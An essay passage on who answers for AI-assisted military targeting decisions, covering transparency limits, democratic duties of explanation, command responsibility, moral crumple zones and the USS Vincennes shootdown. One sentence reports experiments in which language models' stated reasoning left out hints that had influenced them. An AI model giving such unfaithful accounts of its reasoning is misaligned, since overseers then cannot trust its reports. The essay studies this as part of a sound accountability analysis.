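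Explaining the machine also doesn't settle whether a government should have gone to war. *Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) examines the possible use of AI to help governments make that decision, and points out that nobody can later check such advice against what would have happened otherwise. If software predicted an enemy attack and the government struck first, a perfect explanation would show how the software had interpreted the enemy's troop movements, but not whether the attack would have come or whether the government should have tried diplomacy for another week.

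Finally, someone other than the engineers has to decide whether the families receive compensation, whether the analyst faces discipline and whether the minister stays in office.

In *Seeing without knowing*, Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford challenge the more general assumption that seeing inside a system is enough to govern it. They list ten limits of transparency, one of which is that it may have no effect on those powerful enough to ignore it. If abuses continue after everyone knows about them, the public may become more cynical. Organisations can also hide an important fact by releasing too much information. A ministry could give a committee the warehouse system's entire code and 40 million lines of logs, and truthfully say that it had withheld nothing.

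Ananny and Crawford recommend looking across a system, at the people and institutions that make it work, instead of only inside it. For the warehouse, this would mean following the decision from the supplier's contract to the target list and the pilot's orders. Their argument is mostly conceptual and draws on civilian technology, so it doesn't measure how often disclosure fails. Disclosure sometimes works, as when the casualty files that *The New York Times* obtained contributed to the Pentagon's plan for reducing civilian harm.

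### Who is owed an explanation

If full technical disclosure is not the goal, legislators need some way of deciding what to ask for. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (Lazar, 2022) argues that officials who use AI to govern have power over other people, so they need authority from the public and must follow its rules. The public can grant or withdraw that authority sensibly only if it can find out whether officials follow those rules. Officials therefore owe explanations mainly to the political community as a whole, not just to the individuals a decision affects.

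On this account, officials must be able to show which rules the system applied, what evidence it used and whether a small change in the data would have reversed the result. They must also identify the people who contributed and trace their authority back to the voters. Lazar's example is Robodebt, an Australian programme that sent thousands of debt notices to people who had received welfare payments. The software averaged people's incomes under a rule that the government had no right to use, and people could see that this was wrong without understanding a neural network.

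Lazar concludes that technical explanations of how inscrutable models operate are "not essential", but he does want some technical evidence, such as tests of whether a system treats similar cases alike. Engineers would still have plenty of work to do, helping to answer questions about rules and authority.

Lazar applies the argument to armed forces. They need not explain AI-assisted decisions to an adversary, who could exploit the information, but they should explain them to the elected representatives of the people they protect, in a secure setting if necessary. Lazar thinks the need for secrecy affects where the explanation takes place and who hears it, but doesn't weaken the duty to give it. This is a good answer to officials who say that a system is too sensitive to discuss.

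The argument works less well for victims. Lazar describes the people harmed by military decisions as adversaries, but the children who died in Minab were neither adversaries nor members of the American political community. Sparrow, by contrast, says that the relatives of people killed in war are entitled to know who was responsible and what their reasons were. A closed briefing in Washington could satisfy Lazar's requirement without telling the families anything.

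A more practical objection is that people care about results. Many patients would choose a drug that works better over one that doctors understand better. Lazar replies that researchers can measure a drug's effects in trials, and that patients usually have reason to trust their doctors, whose interests match their own. These conditions are often absent when governments use AI, especially in war, where an air force may never learn whom it killed and people near its targets have little reason to trust it.

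Even a system that produces excellent results can lack political accountability. Loi and Spielkamp imagine a company whose chief executive builds sounder principles into its software than the government had asked for. The public may get better decisions, but no one it elected chose the principles behind them. A supplier of targeting software with unusually strict standards for protecting civilians would raise the same problem, and its next chief executive could relax those standards.

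### If there were no explanation at all

Suppose the supplier of the warehouse system has gone bankrupt and lost the model, so nobody can find out why it recommended the building. The commander can still say why she relied on it, which test results she had seen, how much time the analysts had and what she did after the first reports of civilian deaths. The minister can explain the purchase and the number of errors he was prepared to accept. If they reply that nobody could have understood the system, a committee can ask why they used it.

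Lukas Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), defends a version of this view. He attributes any accountability gap to "deliberate or negligent institutional choice" rather than to AI itself. He argues that weapons have never needed intentions of their own, because the law requires the commander to reasonably foresee what a weapon will do. A commander who cannot foresee this should not use the weapon, so she is accountable for her ignorance.

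Filler's model for accountability is the captain of a US Navy ship. She can lose her command if her crew negligently hits another ship while she is asleep, because she was responsible for building a crew that could sail safely without her. He fears that AI will work as a "moral car wash" for leaders, who may come to see a killing as authorised by confidence scores and validation steps rather than as their own decision. He welcomes detailed logs as evidence, but somebody still has to use them to hold people to account.

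Commanders still need some understanding of the systems they use. Filler says that someone who cannot explain when and why a system is reliable has not earned the authority to delegate lethal action to it. Much of that knowledge can come from testing, even if the model remains a black box. He also thinks a commander may be doing wrong by refusing a well-constrained AI system that would have spared civilians. On that view, leaders would have to answer for the systems they rejected as well as those they used.

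The example of the captain suggests how to deal with Matthias's concern about fairness. To send an officer to prison, a prosecutor normally has to prove what she knew and intended. A navy needs much less to relieve her of command, and a committee that wants her to explain herself needs only to show that she held the post. Bovens requires that consequences be possible, but they need not be equally severe for everyone. So although an opaque machine may well leave a prosecutor with nobody to charge, it gives a minister far less of an excuse.

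Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for everything done in a war. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, they propose that a person of sufficiently high standing could give a "blank check" and accept responsibility for whatever an autonomous weapon does. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that such systems do not necessarily create a responsibility gap and that a gap would not necessarily be a problem.

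If a general signed a blank cheque, accepting responsibility in advance for whatever a machine does, the public would at least know whom to ask. But his acceptance would mean very little if he kept his rank and pension after a massacre. Filler's approach has a similar weakness. If the responsibility gap is an institutional choice, someone outside the institution must be able to make it choose differently, yet Filler writes mainly about commanders and says less about legislatures and voters.

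### Blame that lands on the operator

When leaders don't answer for a failure, the blame may fall on whoever was closest to the machine. Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) develops the idea from civilian accidents, and military writers have since applied it to the Kunduz hospital attack.

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Early newspaper reports blamed human error, and the operators had indeed shut off pumps that would have cooled the core. But no instrument in the control room directly showed the water level they needed to know, so they inferred it from another tank and were misled. Managers had also ignored filters that kept clogging.

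Finding that the technology worked can make this problem worse. An autopilot meets its certification standard if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. In 2009, the autopilot on Air France Flight 447 disengaged, the crew lost control, and the plane crashed into the Atlantic, killing 228 people. The autopilot had not malfunctioned by that standard, so only the pilots were left to blame. Elish points out that certification does not cover the interaction between pilot and autopilot, even though decades of research had shown that people are bad at taking over suddenly.

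In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The local police chief soon said that Uber would probably not be at fault. Federal investigators later reported that the software had misclassified the pedestrian, that Uber's system had disabled the car's own emergency braking, and that the safety driver had been looking down. Prosecutors did not charge the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She may have deserved some blame, but others had designed her job, which consisted mainly of watching a machine for hours.

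Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, some of them fatal. The technicians escaped most of the blame because investigators traced the overdoses to the software before the story became widely known. Elish thinks crumple zones form most easily just after a well-publicised accident, so an early and honest explanation could especially help a junior analyst after a strike. However, she chose these cases to illustrate a concept, and they do not show how often operators take the blame unfairly.

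Inquiries easily miss the people between the developer and the operator who connect a new system to an organisation's existing databases, procedures and staff. Müller and colleagues call these people integrators. After a failure, people tend to blame either a design fault or user error, but a decision about which databases to connect is neither. At Minab, an analyst's note reportedly never reached the targeting database, and that missing connection may have mattered more than any model.

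### Are human decisions any clearer?

Defenders of military AI often reply that people are black boxes too. *I, Black Box* (Kovite, 2019) supports this with psychology experiments. In one, people who had memorised the word pair "ocean-moon" were about twice as likely as others to name Tide when asked for a brand of detergent. None of them mentioned the words when explaining their choice. They said they liked the box, or that their mother used Tide. In another experiment, participants saw photographs of two women and chose the more attractive one. The researchers sometimes left them with the picture of the woman they had rejected, and only a quarter noticed. The others readily explained why they preferred her.

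Molly Kovite, a military lawyer, sees the same weakness in combat. In 2011 US soldiers in Afghanistan called in an air attack on girls cutting grass with sickles, whom they took to be armed men building a fighting position. Before the Kunduz attack, an aircrew member asked whether the people outside the building might be civilians. Forces on the ground answered that the Taliban held the compound, so the nine people there were hostile. Kovite hoped that explainable AI would be easier to correct than people making judgments like these.

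Her evidence about people is strong, but her hope for machines now looks too optimistic. In the experiments on language models' stated reasoning, the models left out hints that had influenced them, much as people did in the detergent study.

Lazar offers a better reply to the objection. An institution can establish which procedure its officials followed, what evidence they had, what reasons they gave at the time and whether they had the authority to decide, all without knowing what they were thinking. We know about the exchange before the Kunduz attack because investigators could recover what people said to each other. If human decisions have always been partly opaque, courts and parliaments have always managed without complete explanations, and they can continue to do so when software is involved.

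### What the tapes from the USS Vincennes showed

The shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 is a useful test because investigators had an unusually good technical record. On 3 July 1988 the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked aircraft by radar, received their transponder signals and recorded the data on tape. The crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter and sent radio warnings, but got no reply. Captain Will Rogers authorised them to fire, and they launched two missiles about seven minutes after the airliner took off.

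Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave the first full official account that day, relying on what the ship had reported. Over the next four years, US officials had to correct most of the important details.

| | What officials first said | What turned out to be true | When officials acknowledged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner's route | Outside the commercial corridor | Inside it | August 1988 |
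| Airliner's altitude | Descending towards the ship | Climbing | August 1988 |
| Airliner's signals | Linked to an F-14 | A civilian code | August 1988 |
| Ship's position | In international waters | In Iranian waters | July 1992 |

Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the military inquiry, found from the tapes that Aegis had recorded the airliner on a normal commercial flight. The crew's reports of a descent did not match the data on their own ship. To explain the military signal, Fogarty's team thought an operator had probably left the system querying the area around Bandar Abbas airport, where a military aircraft may have responded.

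The inquiry attributed the remaining errors largely to stress and to the crew seeing what it expected to see. Later analysts suggested another possible cause for the reports that the airliner was descending. The system had given the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to a distant American aircraft that was descending. Anyone who asked about the old number would have received accurate data about the American aircraft instead of the airliner. The inquiry had already recommended better displays, because the ship's large screens did not show clearly whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

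The Pentagon published a censored version of Fogarty's report on 19 August, less than seven weeks after the attack. Compared with the silence over Minab, this was fast and fairly candid, since the report contradicted what the country's most senior officer had told the public. The navy also learned from it, funding a long research programme on how people make decisions under stress and using the results to design better displays.

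The government was much slower to correct its account of where the ship had been. In December 1988 the UN's civil aviation agency placed the Vincennes inside Iranian territorial waters, but its report attracted less attention than the official American version. In July 1992 *Newsweek* and ABC's *Nightline* released a joint investigation, and Crowe, who had retired, acknowledged on *Nightline* that the ship had been in Iranian waters when it fired. *Newsweek* accused the government of a cover-up, which Crowe denied before a House committee later that month.

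The ship's position raises questions about decisions that Rogers and his superiors made before the airliner appeared on radar. Rogers had taken his cruiser towards the gunboats. David Carlson, who commanded a nearby American frigate, wrote in 1989 that the Vincennes had been too aggressive in the weeks before the attack. The Reagan administration had sent warships into the Gulf during the Iran-Iraq War. After an Iraqi missile killed 37 sailors on the USS Stark in 1987, the navy had made clear that captains should not wait for an attack before defending themselves. Analysing radar tapes could not show whether these policies were good.

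The US government punished nobody. Fogarty recommended no disciplinary action. The defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, rejected a proposal to censure the officer who coordinated the ship's air defence. That officer later received a commendation medal, and in 1990 Rogers received the Legion of Merit for his whole period in command. President Reagan expressed deep regret. In 1996 the United States agreed, without admitting legal liability, to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims as part of a settlement that ended Iran's case at the International Court of Justice.

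It may have been right not to punish the crew, who had a few minutes to decide while their ship was in a gunfight. But senior officials also avoided justifying the ship's position while voters were still paying attention. Congress held hearings in the autumn of 1988, including one at which psychologists explained how stress distorts judgement. By the time Crowe made his admission, Reagan had left office and George Bush, his vice president, was near the end of his own term as president.

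One case cannot establish a general rule, and Aegis displayed data for people to interpret instead of recommending targets as Maven does. Still, investigators at Minab or elsewhere are unlikely to get a much better record than the Aegis tapes. The tapes were essential for correcting the false account of the airliner, which might otherwise have stood for years, but they did not force any official to answer for the decisions that had brought the ship there.

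### When an explanation is needed, and when it distracts

Investigators need technical evidence to tell a malfunction from misuse. Suppose a drone attacks a bus. A sensor may have failed, in which case the supplier has to answer for it. Or the drone may have worked as specified, but the commander sent it into a dust storm despite a warning in the manual that it confused buses with lorries in those conditions. Or the software may have identified the bus correctly and an operator overrode it. The wreckage could look the same in all three cases, and everyone involved has reasons to blame someone else. Without the logs and an understanding of how the system classified the bus, an inquiry might punish the wrong person.

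A quick explanation is useful for other reasons too. If the software is at fault, every unit using the same version may be about to repeat the mistake. A criminal court needs proof of what the defendant could have known, and legislators need a way to check what officials tell them about a machine.

An explanation becomes a distraction when officials use it to limit what others may ask. They can confine an inquiry to the software, or refuse to comment until engineers have finished their analysis, although they already know who approved the purchase and how many strikes they ordered each day. They can also announce that the system performed as designed and treat the matter as closed, when that finding should lead a committee to ask who approved the design, what errors they expected and why they considered those errors acceptable.

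A committee could avoid much of this by separating the technical investigation from its questioning of the minister. Engineers would need months and access to secret files to find out why a system recommended a building as a target. Meanwhile, the committee could question the minister about anything that did not depend on their findings. To sort the questions, members could ask whether the answer would change if the machine had worked exactly as intended. Questions about why the system misclassified a building would have to wait for the engineers, but the minister could explain the decision to give analysts four minutes for each target the day after the strike.
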